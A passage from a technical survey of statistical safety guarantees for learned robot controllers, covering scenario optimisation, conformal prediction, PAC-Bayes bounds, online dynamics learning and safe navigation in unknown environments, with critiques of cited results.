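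This is a form of scenario optimisation, in which a designer chooses parameters that satisfy N randomly sampled constraints and then bounds the chance that those parameters violate a newly sampled one. The bound depends on how many parameters the designer can adjust. According to *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (2016), at most n of the samples determine the solution when there are n decision variables, however large N is. Here δ is the only variable, so there is little room for overfitting.

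For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, Lin and Bansal's formula requires 75,683 states per round, about twice the zero-failure bound. Each round gives a bad set another chance to pass, but the loop usually stops after three or four, and with β this small the repeated tests add little risk.

They applied the method to three cars that drive at constant speed and steer to avoid each other, a system with nine state variables. The loop removed 26% of the learned safe set. Of a million new states tested from the remaining set, five failed, 200 times fewer than the bound allows. For a single car with three state variables and a well-trained network, the loop removed nothing.

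One threshold for the whole state space can exclude more states than necessary. When the researchers stopped training early, most errors occurred near one heading, but the higher threshold removed states at every heading. They then trained a second network to sort states into ten groups by expected error and ran the loop on each group, which enlarged the certified set by 35%.

The loop is also sensitive to outliers, because one failure at a high Ṽ can remove a large region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore accept some failures and use the binomial condition. For the three cars, lowering the safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the certified volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81, but made the permitted share of unsafe states 26 times as large.

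They also retrained the network to predict the safety margins that its own controller achieves in simulation, with most weight on errors that overstate safety. The table shows the certified volume at a safety level of 99.99%:

| System | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

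The gain was largest where the original network was worst. In that case, much of the conservatism came from the safety estimate, and the controller was safer than its certificate guaranteed.

These percentages are shares of the certified set's volume. A nominal controller that often pushes the system towards the edge of the set may meet the unsafe states much more often than uniform sampling does. The simulations also cover a limited time and leave out disturbances.

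A designer may also care about properties that played no part in the optimisation, such as passenger comfort. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Care, Campi and Garatti, 2026) derives upper bounds on the probability of violating such a property. Under further assumptions, it also derives lower bounds, which help a designer judge how conservative the upper bounds are.

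### Turning past errors into a margin

Pass-or-fail results don't show how far off a prediction was. Split conformal prediction uses the size of past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance. Engineers run 99 test stops not used in training and record how much each true distance exceeds the prediction. They sort these errors and add the 95th smallest, say 1.2 m, to every later prediction. The next stop then has at least a 95% probability of staying within the corrected distance.

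To see why, put the next error together with the 99 old ones. If the order of the 100 errors carries no information, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With a rank of 95 or lower, it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. In general, with n calibration errors and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, show that this ranking is a scenario problem with one variable, the margin, in which the designer discards the largest errors.

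The argument works for any distribution of errors and any network, although a poor network leads to a large margin. It requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration errors and the new error is equally likely. Independent stops on the same mix of roads satisfy this, but successive errors within one run usually don't, and neither do summer tests followed by winter driving.

The number of recorded errors also limits the coverage that ranks can guarantee. With 99 errors, 99% coverage requires a margin equal to the largest one. For 99.9% coverage, the formula gives a rank of 100, which exceeds the number of errors, so no finite margin is enough. Even when a margin exists, the outcomes outside it can be extreme. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set may cover a future sample with the required probability and still be far from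 the full set of states the system can reach.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. About one in 40 sets of 99 errors gives a true coverage below 90%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore uses a guarantee that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the calibration set actually drawn. This guarantee requires more data. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) calculate that keeping coverage within half a percentage point of 95%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, requires 72,347 samples, while a tolerance of five points requires 1,047.

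Dietrich and colleagues also found a mistake in Lin and Bansal's conformal derivation. It sets α to (k + 1)/(N + 1) after counting k failures, but α must not depend on the data. The certified volumes are unaffected, because direct counting on fresh samples gives the same binomial bound. Making the conformal argument valid for every possible k loosens the bound on the error rate, which rises from 2.26% to 2.80% in an example with an oscillator and 1,500 samples. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend direct counting for a tight bound with few assumptions, and see conformal prediction as a way to improve a poor initial set.

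### When the margin changes the data

A safety margin affects how a machine moves, and this can break exchangeability. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) tested a filter for a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches. The filter uses a learned value function and a learned backup controller. From 10,000 calibration states, they measured how much the value function overstated the margin the backup achieved. They then subtracted the resulting conformal correction from every value, so the backup took over earlier.

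Without a filter, the car crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. With five separately trained filters and α = 0.06, the rate ranged from 2% to 22%. The filter with the largest correction was the least safe. Tabbara and colleagues think that its backup took over while the other cars were still far away, which led it into states it had rarely seen in training. Extra caution therefore made this filter less safe, which would not happen with a backup that works everywhere.

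Their remedy is to freeze the filter and then test the complete system from new random starting states. They make the same mistake in choosing α, but direct counting again gives a valid bound. The 50 trials are weak evidence because even the best result, one failure, is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.1% at 95% confidence. Choosing the best of five filters after seeing the results weakens even that claim.

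The same problem arises when people or vehicles react to the robot. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) assumes that a change of size Δ in the robot's policy can shift their paths by at most LΔ. Adding LΔ to the old margin then keeps the guarantee valid for the new policy. Small updates need little extra margin, but the designer has to know L.

### From one step to a whole run

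Small per-step risks add up over a run. A controller that makes 100 decisions a second takes 6,000 steps in a minute, so a risk limit of 0.001 per step adds up to 6. This sum, called the union bound, is an upper limit on the risk for the whole minute, but it is useless here because no probability exceeds 1.

The chance of at least one failure within the minute depends on how failures cluster. It is 99.75% if failures are independent, but can be as low as 0.1% if they all fall in the same rare runs. A per-step guarantee does not distinguish between these cases.

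Bounding the risk over longer blocks of steps helps tighten the total bound. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the risk over several steps at a time and adds up the bounds, so the total grows at most linearly with time. If a block of 20 steps has a failure probability of at most 0.001, the bound for a minute falls from 6 to 0.3.

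The usual solution is to give each run a single score, such as its largest prediction error, because complete runs from independent starts are exchangeable even though the steps within them are not. With 99 calibration runs, the 95th smallest score bounds the error at every step of a new run with probability at least 95%. Scoring whole runs can also greatly reduce the data needed. Limiting the risk to 1% per minute by splitting it over 6,000 steps requires at least 599,999 calibration errors under conformal prediction, while whole-run scores require only 99 runs.

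*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses the worst value along a run in this way to certify stability and safety. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) combines the idea with a control barrier function. Its score is a bound on the model error over the whole run, and the barrier condition includes a margin for errors up to the conformal threshold r. If the error stays below r, a machine that starts in the safe set remains there until the run ends at time T. The error stays below r for the entire run with probability at least 1 − α, so the safety guarantee holds with at least that probability.

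A score can also simply record whether the run was safe. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses a score that is zero exactly when a run passes its safety test, so the method is close to counting failures.

Whole-run margins can be conservative. If the error is 0.1 m on straight roads but reaches 1 m in one sharp bend, the car needs a 1 m margin everywhere. Dividing each error by its typical size in that situation before taking the maximum allows a smaller margin on the straight roads. The guarantee also ends at time T. If each one-minute run has a 1% risk, the union bound only limits the risk over an hour to 60%.

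### Coverage when conditions drift

Weighted conformal prediction handles a known change in the mix of conditions. It weights each calibration error by the frequency of its conditions in deployment divided by their frequency in calibration. Suppose the test mix is 90% dry roads and 10% wet, and the 99 test stops include 90 on dry roads and 9 on wet ones. If half of the stops in deployment are on wet roads, a dry stop gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a wet stop 0.5/0.1 = 5.

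The margin is now the error at which the running sum of weights, added from the smallest error to the largest, first reaches 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new stop. For a new wet stop, the total is 50 + 45 + 5 = 100, and the 99 old errors have a combined weight of exactly 95. The sum therefore reaches 95 only at the largest old error, so the margin rises from the 95th smallest error to the largest.

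This weighting restores 95% coverage on average if the weights are correct and wet roads still produce the same errors. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* notes that the method requires known ratios between the old and new probabilities. Weighting cannot help with ice if none of the test stops was on ice.

Adaptive conformal inference does not need to know how conditions change. After each step, the controller compares the actual error with the margin and updates the miss rate it aims for:

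α_next = α_now + λ(α − m)

Here m is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the target and so widens the margin, while a run of successes slowly narrows it. In the standard version, the share of misses over T steps is at most α plus

(max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(λT)

whatever the sequence of errors. With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, this extra term is 0.016 for a minute at 100 steps a second, so up to 396 of the 6,000 steps may be misses. Over a single second the term is 0.96 and the bound is useless.

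The formula limits how many misses there are but not when they happen. After a long drive on dry roads, the margin may be small, and the first miss may come on the first patch of ice, just before an obstacle. The filter by Huriot and colleagues has this kind of long-run guarantee.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses adaptive margins in a filter that uses a learned model to predict the effects of actions. It caps the margin at a value calibrated on whole runs, so that a few large errors cannot make the filter arbitrarily cautious. The cap increases the permitted share of misses by a tolerance. The bound on misses then holds only with a chosen probability, and only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which brings back part of the assumption that adaptive methods normally avoid.

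### Controllers for new environments

A robot trained in 100 rooms may have adapted to those rooms, so its failure rate can be lower there than in new ones. One solution is to test it in other rooms. PAC-Bayes bounds instead take the failure rate in the training rooms and add a penalty for how much the controller has adapted to them. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability and has a known tolerance.

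Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, assume that training and future environments are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. Before seeing any environment, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over controllers. Training then produces another distribution P, and the robot draws its controller from P. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

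N is the number of training environments. If the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the collision rate. KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution over controllers from P₀. For 50 candidate controllers with equal initial probabilities, it is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. The training algorithm minimises the whole right-hand side, so it adapts to the training environments only when this reduces the training cost by more than it increases the divergence penalty.

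In their simulations, a wheeled robot drove among random cylinders using 20 distance readings. The researchers chose among 50 simple steering rules and computed a somewhat tighter version of the bound at 99% confidence. They then estimated the true collision rate in 100,000 new environments:

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
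| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More environments mainly tightened the guarantee and hardly changed the robot's behaviour. For comparison, testing one finished controller in 100 separate environments and seeing nine collisions gives a bound of about 18%. PAC-Bayes gives nearly the same bound without setting any environments aside.

The gap between the guaranteed and observed failure rates was larger for a neural network that grasped objects. After training on 2,000 objects, its failure rate was guaranteed to be at most 29.4%, and it failed on 18% of 1,000 new objects. For a small drone, the guaranteed maximum was 11.4%, and 2 of 20 real flights failed. Twenty flights are too few to confirm that bound, since the true failure rate could be as high as about 28% at 95% confidence. The drone had also trained in simulated environments, so the assumption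 that training and test environments came from the same distribution held only approximately.

Failure rates like these are too high for a car. The bound also applies to the average failure rate across environments, so a robot that fails in every narrow corridor can satisfy it if narrow corridors are rare.

Majumdar and colleagues also extend the bound to environments from a different distribution, provided that the new distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the training distribution is at most B. In their test, the average obstacle radius increased by 0.11 m, and B was 0.0819. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed upper bound on the collision rate was 19.7%, compared with 7.0% for the original distribution. The measured rate after the change was 8.2%.

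Adding training environments cannot remove most of this gap. Even if the designer knew the collision rate in the original environments exactly, the bound would be about 17%, because it covers every change of that size, including one that makes the most difficult environments much more common. The designer also must choose B before deployment, usually without data from the new environments.

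## Learning the dynamics during operation

In the earlier wall example, a robot that allows for a drift of 0.5 m/s stops half a metre from the wall even in still air. If the robot measures its own motion, it can predict the current drift and keep a smaller allowance for the prediction's error. The hard part is bounding that error while the data are still coming in.

### The learning loop

Methods that learn the dynamics in use repeat four steps:

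1. Predict the residual dynamics d from recent data. Call the prediction d̂.
2. Find a bound q on the prediction error.
3. Choose an input that is safe for every residual between d̂ − q and d̂ + q.
4. Record how the machine moves and return to step 1.

For the robot at the wall, where ẋ = u + d, the barrier condition becomes

u ≥ −γx − d̂ + q

If the nominal controller keeps driving towards the wall, the robot settles at a distance of (q + d − d̂)/γ. In still air, with d̂ = 0, q = 0.05 m/s and γ = 1 per second, it stops 5 cm from the wall instead of 50 cm.

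If a draught starts pushing the robot towards the wall at 0.5 m/s, the robot crosses the boundary after about 0.1 seconds unless the loop has detected the change by then. Learning the dynamics means assuming how well past data describe current conditions, instead of assuming how large the disturbance is.

### Three models of the error

The oldest approach is to write the residual as d(x) = Y(x)θ, where Y contains known functions and θ contains unknown constants. For a drone, Y might contain the square of the airspeed and θ a drag coefficient. With robust adaptive barriers, the controller estimates θ during operation and adds a margin to the barrier condition to account for the remaining estimation error.

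*Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues, 2026) estimates such constants while learning a near-optimal controller. The method adds a variable to the state that grows without limit as the machine nears the edge of the safe set, so proving safety means proving that this variable stays finite. The designer must know an upper bound on the size of θ, and the recorded data must be varied enough to determine the constants separately. If the drift is θ₁ + θ₂x, for example, measurements at x = 1 determine only the sum of the two constants, and separating them requires a measurement at another point, such as x = 2. The estimator therefore keeps a small set of past records and replaces one only when the new record makes the least certain combination of constants easier to determine.

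This approach fails if Y lacks a relevant function or if the constants change, and more data may not reveal the mistake. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian models with fixed functions become overconfident when the functions are wrong.

A Gaussian process needs no list of functions. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two states are related, and the process returns a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ that is small near the data. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* uses such a process for the whole dynamics, including the effect of the inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, each component of the true dynamics stays within √β · σ of μ at every state and input and after every update, where

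√β = B + √( ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(m/δ) )

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the data points, s describes the size of the measurement noise, and m is the number of state variables. B is an upper bound on the norm of the true function, where the norm measures roughly how large and how uneven the function is. With one state variable, B = 1, s = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a kernel scaled to 1, a hundred measurements at the same state give σ = 0.01 and √β = 5.3. The band at that state is ±0.053, whereas B alone would allow ±1.

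A single δ covers the whole operation, however long it lasts. But the designer has to assume a value for B, because the data don't determine it, and the band can be too narrow if the true function is more uneven than assumed. The theory also requires that the dynamics stay fixed. After a motor fault, old measurements keep the band narrow around a model that no longer applies.

Neural networks can fit complicated residuals but do not provide error bounds by themselves. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) adds a bound using conformal prediction, which computes a margin from recent prediction errors.

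| Error model | What the designer supplies | What the bound covers | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants times known functions | The functions and a limit on the constants | All times, if the constants stay fixed | A missing function, changing constants or uniform data |
| Gaussian process | A kernel, a norm bound and a noise bound | All states and times together, with probability 1 − δ | A more uneven function than assumed, or changing dynamics |
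| Neural network with conformal bound | A network and, for the proved bound, limits on rates of change | Each moment separately, with probability 1 − α | Recent errors that do not represent the next one |

Most of these methods also assume that sensors measure the full state. In *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) estimate the unmeasured part with a neural network and require the barrier condition to hold for every state within a distance ε of the estimate. The filter needs ε to keep the state in a known region, but ε is valid only while the state stays there. To avoid this circularity, they use a control law that confines the state to a larger region whatever ε is, and then calculate ε for that region.

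### How Neural Barriers works

Three processes run in parallel. The safety filter sets the input 100 times a second, another process updates the error bound 10 times a second, and a third retrains the network about twice a second. The network can therefore learn from ten seconds of data without delaying the filter. The robust adaptive barrier that Pan and colleagues used for comparison has to process its stored history at every control step, which limited it to half a second of data.

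The network outputs a rate of change. During training, the program adds this output to the nominal model, integrates the sum forwards in time and compares the predicted states with the measured ones. This method works with irregularly timed measurements and avoids training on noisy derivatives.

Whenever a new network replaces the old one, the program empties the calibration set and refills it with data recorded after the change, so it never tests a network on the data used to train it. It gives newer errors more weight. The filter then allows for every residual within D of the prediction in each state variable.

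Nobody can observe the true residual directly, so Pan and colleagues calculate D in two ways. The approximate formula divides the measured change of state by the length of the time step, subtracts the nominal model and treats the result as the true residual. The other formula comes from a theorem and uses errors in the predicted state:

D = ½(L_t l_t + L_h l_h) + (L_h + 2)q

Here q is the conformal bound on the state error. L_t and L_h bound how quickly the true and learned residuals vary with the state, and l_t and l_h bound how quickly the true and predicted states vary with time. The designer can limit L_h through the design of the network but has to assume a value for L_t. Better predictions reduce q but leave most of the first term unchanged.

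### A simulated robot under a changing force

In the main simulation, a robot tries to follow a circle of radius 2 m, but a spherical obstacle of radius 3 m covers the whole circle. The best it can do is skim the obstacle's surface, and without any disturbance it stays 0.04 m away on average. An unknown force then alternately pulls the robot towards the centre and pushes it away, with a strength proportional to its distance from the centre. The figures are averages over ten trials:

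| Filter | Mean distance from obstacle (m) | Time in violation | Time true residual was inside the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 1.59 | 0% | 100% |
| Robust adaptive, tuned | 0.28 | 42.5% | Not reported |
| Neural Barriers, approximate bound | 0.36 | 0% | 64% |
| Same, with network trained beforehand | 0.16 | 0% | 70% |
| Neural Barriers, proved bound | 2.62 | 0% | 97% |

The worst-case filter derived its bound from observed data, so the bound was less crude than one fixed during design. Neural Barriers with the approximate formula still came much closer to the obstacle, with an average distance of only 0.18 m after the first 20 seconds.

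The adaptive filter had suitable functions for this force, but it failed because the "constants" it assumed to be fixed swung back and forth with time. Its violations were frequent but shallow, about 7 cm at the deepest. Under a steady pull towards the obstacle, it stayed safe and kept 0.10 m away, compared with 0.16 m for Neural Barriers. With several obstacles, however, its estimates did not converge, and under a steady push the robot's average distance was 4.9 billion metres.

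The good results for Neural Barriers depend on a target coverage of only 60% and on using the approximate formula in the filter. Pan and colleagues chose the low coverage because they found that wider intervals made the robot too cautious at the start. With the theorem's bound instead of the approximate formula, the robot stayed 2.62 m away, about a metre further than with the worst-case filter. The theorem's bound did help under steady forces, where it cut the distance from 1.61 to 1.10 m for a pull and from 2.96 to 1.45 m for a push.

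Much of D does not depend on how well the network predicts. A robot circling 3 m from the centre at 0.5 radians per second moves at 1.5 m/s. For this force, L_t is about 1 per second squared, so the true residual alone adds 0.75 m/s² to D, and the network adds a further term. The force peaks at 3 m/s² at that distance.

Some of this width may be avoidable. The proof compares predictions over a full unit of time, but the calibration errors come from predictions one sample ahead, which is 0.01 seconds here. Over a step of length Δ, a similar argument limits the residual error at the start of the step to q/Δ + LΔ/2, where L = L_t l_t + L_h l_h. At this sampling rate, the state error q is multiplied by 100, while the second term, which doesn't depend on the data, shrinks to a hundredth of its size. The bound could be much tighter if the state measurements are accurate.

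The theorem also assumes that the residual depends only on the state. The simulated force changes even when the robot stands still, so a proof for this experiment would need another term for how fast the force changes.

### Coverage at one moment and safety at all times

Pan and colleagues claim safety at all times with probability at least 1 − α, but their bound covers the true residual with that probability at each moment separately. As with the per-step guarantees described earlier, the chance that it holds for a whole run depends on how the misses cluster. With 60% coverage and independent misses, the chance that all 100 intervals in one second contained the true residual would be less than one in a billion billion.

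In the simulation, the true residual lay outside the approximate bound 36% of the time, yet the robot never entered the obstacle. Many such errors are harmless. In the wall example, if the drift towards the wall is weaker than predicted, the robot stops further away. Other errors are too brief for the robot to reach the obstacle. The lack of collisions is therefore experimental evidence about this robot and these forces, and does not follow from the theorem. Ten trials without a violation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

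The stated coverage of 1 − α also omits an allowance for drift. Giving recent errors more weight reduces the influence of outdated conditions, but the general coverage guarantee for such weights still subtracts this allowance from 1 − α. In the simulations, coverage started below the target and approached it after about ten seconds of data.

The earlier conformal methods score complete runs, so they require previous runs under the same conditions. A machine that has just encountered an unfamiliar wind has none. The Gaussian-process band covers all times at once, but it assumes that the dynamics do not change.

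### A drone in wind

Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram drone in figures of eight while three fans blew air at 7.6 m/s. The filter had to keep the drone at least 1 m, measured horizontally, from the centres of two obstacles. It used the approximate formula with a target coverage of 90% and one second of calibration data. The results are averages over five trials, and the closest approach is converted here from the reported barrier values:

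| Filter | Mean distance beyond the 1 m limit (m) | Time in violation | Closest approach relative to the limit (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.27 | 0.06% | +1 |
| Robust adaptive, functions of position | 0.06 | 53.1% | −6 |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 500 samples | 0.18 | 1.43% | −12 |
| Neural Barriers, first training after 2,400 samples | 0.16 | 0.38% | −0.5 |
| Neural Barriers, one stage of prior training | 0.14 | 0.41% | −1.5 |
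| Neural Barriers, two stages of prior training | 0.12 | 1.38% | −2.5 |

The pre-trained version breached the safety distance for 0.38% of the 150-second flight, or a little over half a second. The drone was still far from the obstacle's centre during these breaches, but they contradict the description of this version as safe throughout the experiment. The version that started learning after 500 samples, about four seconds of data, broke the limit less often than the adaptive filter but by twice as much.

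Waiting for 2,400 samples before the first training made the violations less frequent and less deep. A second stage of prior training brought the drone closer to the limit and more than tripled the time in violation. Noise, filtering delays and sharp changes at the edge of the airstream could all contribute to the violations. The comparison supports the practical case for learning. Every learned version flew closer to the limit than the worst-case filter and was in violation far less than the adaptive filters, though none was as safe as the worst-case filter.

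### Which mistakes matter

A machine does not need an accurate model everywhere. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, determine which errors in a learned constraint are harmless. Their filter selects the permitted input closest to the nominal controller's. The best safe policy is the one this filter would produce if it permitted exactly the inputs that keep the system in the maximal safe set.

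An unsafe input is critical if it is at least as close to the nominal input as the best safe input is. A learned constraint that permits the best safe policy reproduces that policy throughout the maximal safe set if and only if it excludes every critical input.

Suppose the nominal controller proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², and only accelerations of −2 m/s² or below are safe. The safe input closest to the proposal is −2, at a distance of 3. Unsafe inputs above −2 and up to 4 are critical because the filter might choose one of them instead. An input of 5 is also unsafe, but the constraint may wrongly permit it because −2 is closer to the proposal. This mistake becomes dangerous only if the constraint also rejects the nearby safe inputs. For example, if it forbids everything from −5 to −2, the filter picks 5.

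The result also explains why a machine can learn by following its nominal controller. The filter keeps trying critical inputs until the data rule them out, and it does not need to explore the others. In a test with one state variable, the learner collected 196 samples over 20 short episodes. Its final constraint excluded 43% of the safe state–input pairs, but the resulting policy differed from the best safe one by only 2% of the input range on average.

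The learner entered the failure set four times while learning. It had no model for recognising critical inputs, so it had to try some. Such failures are acceptable in simulation or for a robot that can fall over without much damage. The critical set also changes with the nominal controller, so a controller that keeps learning may need to explore again. When the nominal controller chose inputs at random, every unsafe input mattered and the learner had to recover almost the whole safe set.

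### Exploring without leaving safety

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* avoids failures during learning by combining caution about safety with optimism about information. Each exploratory plan must avoid failure and end in a known safe set under every model in the Gaussian-process band. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a state where the band is still wide.

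The machine may not reach that state, because its true dynamics are unknown, but it still takes a measurement where the model was uncertain. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the machine takes this measurement where it intended to. If the path departs by more than noise and small model errors can explain, the model was uncertain somewhere along the way, and the machine has measured the dynamics there. Because the dynamics are a function of limited unevenness, measurements can provide only a limited amount of new information, so exploration ends after a finite number of plans.

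SageDynX, an algorithm from the same work, avoids wasting time on exploring everything. It compares the highest reward that any remaining model allows with the reward that the best cautious plan is sure to achieve, and stops exploring when the two are close enough, even if large parts of the model are still uncertain. While exploring, it keeps a valid route back to the safe set, much as backup filters do, but rarely has to take it.

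With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine stays safe throughout and ends with a policy close to the best one, without needing a reset to its starting point. The best policy here is the one with the highest reward over a finite planning horizon, among those the machine can reach by gradual changes from policies it already knows to be safe. If every series of gradual changes leading to a faster policy includes an unsafe policy, the machine never finds the faster one.

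Learning can also take a very long time. For Matérn kernels, a common family, the work proves a lower bound on the number of measurements that grows as (1/ε)^(2 + n/ν), where ε is the tolerance, n the number of state variables and ν the smoothness of the kernel. With ν = 2.5, halving the tolerance multiplies this bound by 12 for four variables and by 111 for twelve. Smoother kernels need far fewer measurements but require stronger assumptions about the machine.

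In simulation, SageDynX controlled a car with four state variables and a drone with six. Its tracking error was measured relative to a controller that knew the exact dynamics. The accumulated error was about a tenth of that of a controller that did not learn, and about a tenth of that of one that explored before pursuing the task. Computing one control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds. The software checks a finite sample of models from the Gaussian process instead of the whole band. This makes the method fast enough to use but adds another approximation to examine before relying on the theorem.

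### Blending a learner with a safe controller

A machine can also improve its controller without learning a new safe set. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, give control to a mixture of a learned policy and a fixed safe one. Their method, AutoSafe, applies

u = (1 − λ) u_learned + λ u_safe

The weight λ depends on the normalised safety margin r, which is 1 deep inside the safe set and 0 at its edge:

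λ = (exp(p(1 − r)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

The learner adjusts the sharpness p between 1 and 25. At half the full margin, p = 1 gives the safe controller 38% of the control, while p = 25 gives it almost none. At the edge, the safe controller's weight λ is always 1, so it has full control. Random exploration also decreases toward the edge because the mixture scales down the learned policy's noise.

Blending is used because a filter that switches abruptly can hide the effects of the learner's choices. If the filter replaces many different unsafe inputs with the same safe one, the learner observes the same outcome for all of them and cannot learn which was better. Oh and colleagues proved that training with a perfect filter need not reduce final performance, but their theorem does not guarantee that a practical algorithm will learn quickly or stably.

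Cao and colleagues tested this with a balancing task in which the safe controller pulled a cart towards the centre while the learner had to hold it 10 or 20 cm away. With abrupt switching, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and learning stalled. With AutoSafe, the learner raised p as the conflict grew, which reduced the safe controller's influence inside the safe set.

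They then compared AutoSafe with a switching filter that used the same safe controller and the same safety margin. The figures are averages over five random seeds, and a higher return is better:

| Task | Return, switching | Violations, switching | Return, AutoSafe | Violations, AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 384.5 | 0 | 477.7 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 | 0 | −131.2 | 0 |
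| Drone | 17.5 | 50.0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 | 0.2 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The difference is large for the drone but smaller than the variation between seeds for the four-legged robot. A filter based on control barrier functions did much worse than both on the robot. However, it applied the barrier condition directly to the raw state limits and often had no feasible input, so this result is weak evidence about well-designed barriers.

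The switching filter's 50 violations on the drone also raise a question about the certificate, since a truly invariant safe set and a timely switch would have prevented them. The safe controller and its safe set came from a linear model that omits the unknown nonlinear part of the dynamics. AutoSafe avoided violations by acting earlier, but this does not prove that the underlying set is safe. Mixing a safe input with an unsafe one does not guarantee a safe input, so the formal argument still depends on the safe controller taking over completely at the edge of the set.

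A small onboard computer ran the blended controller 50 times a second on a physical cart and pole, while a remote workstation updated the learned part. Over three runs, the learner improved and relied less on the safe controller. The safe set stayed the same, so if the original model is too cautious, the learner cannot go beyond that model's limits.

### Why learning needs a safe starting point

Suppose a robot is at the edge of its permitted space, a draught is pushing it outwards, and nobody knows which way round its motor is wired. Staying inside requires a positive input under one wiring and a negative input under the other. No learning algorithm can guarantee safety in this case, because the robot has no data yet to tell the wirings apart and any first input will take it over the edge under at least one of them.

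With 0.2 m to spare, the robot can safely test how its motor is wired. If the draught is at most 0.5 m/s, a test push of 0.1 m/s for 0.1 seconds moves the robot at most 6 cm. This guarantee depends on limits set beforehand on the strength of the draught and of the motor's response, because without them no distance would be enough to ensure safety.

Each method supplies this initial knowledge differently. Satharasi and colleagues assume a limit on the unknown constants. SageDynX starts in a set where a known controller keeps the machine safe under every model in the initial band. Cao and colleagues derive their safe controller from a model. Neural Barriers assumes rates of change for its proof and needs initial data before its network is useful. Measurements can then expand what the machine may safely do, but the first measurement must be taken in a state already known to be safe.

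## Static surroundings discovered by sensors

A robot entering an unfamiliar building must also start in a state known to be safe and work outwards from there. Its sensors have limited range and cannot detect what is behind obstacles, so every guarantee in this setting includes an assumption about space the robot has not yet observed. The methods differ mainly in this assumption.

### Unseen space as an obstacle

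The most cautious assumption is that all unseen space is solid. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) builds a safety filter on this assumption. Let M(t) be the space that the sensors have found to be free up to time t. The failure set is everything outside M(t), including places the robot hasn't looked at. A reachability computation then gives the value function and the safe set W(t), the states from which the robot can stay inside M(t) forever under the worst disturbance. The planner keeps control inside W(t), and the filter takes over at its boundary.

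The designer has to supply the first region of free space. A robot that can stand still needs only the floor under it, while a vehicle that cannot stop, such as a fixed-wing aircraft, needs room to circle.

Because the obstacles are fixed, the known free space M(t) can gain points but never lose them. A controller that keeps the robot inside the old free space also keeps it inside the new one, so every state in the old safe set is also in the new safe set. The robot can therefore safely use a safe set that is ten seconds old, although an updated set might give it more room to move.

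Delays still make the robot slower, so Bajcsy and colleagues update the value function V only where the map has changed:

1. At newly seen points, set V to the distance from the edge of the free space. Everywhere else, keep the old V.
2. Put the new points and their grid neighbours on a list, and run one backward step of the reachability computation for the listed points only.
3. Drop the points whose value did not change, add the neighbours of the rest, and repeat until the list is empty.

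The old V never exceeds the old distance to the edge, and that distance never decreases as free space grows. The computation therefore starts at or below the starting value of a full computation. A lower starting value cannot produce a higher result, so the shortcut may miss some safe states but never certifies an unsafe one.

In simulation, a car with three state variables and a top speed of 1 m/s had to get past an obstacle it did not know about, while an unknown drift pushed it by up to 0.1 m/s in each direction. It carried either a laser scanner that saw 3 m all round or a camera that saw 20 m ahead within a 60-degree cone. The table gives the mean time for one update and the share of states that the local method excluded unnecessarily:

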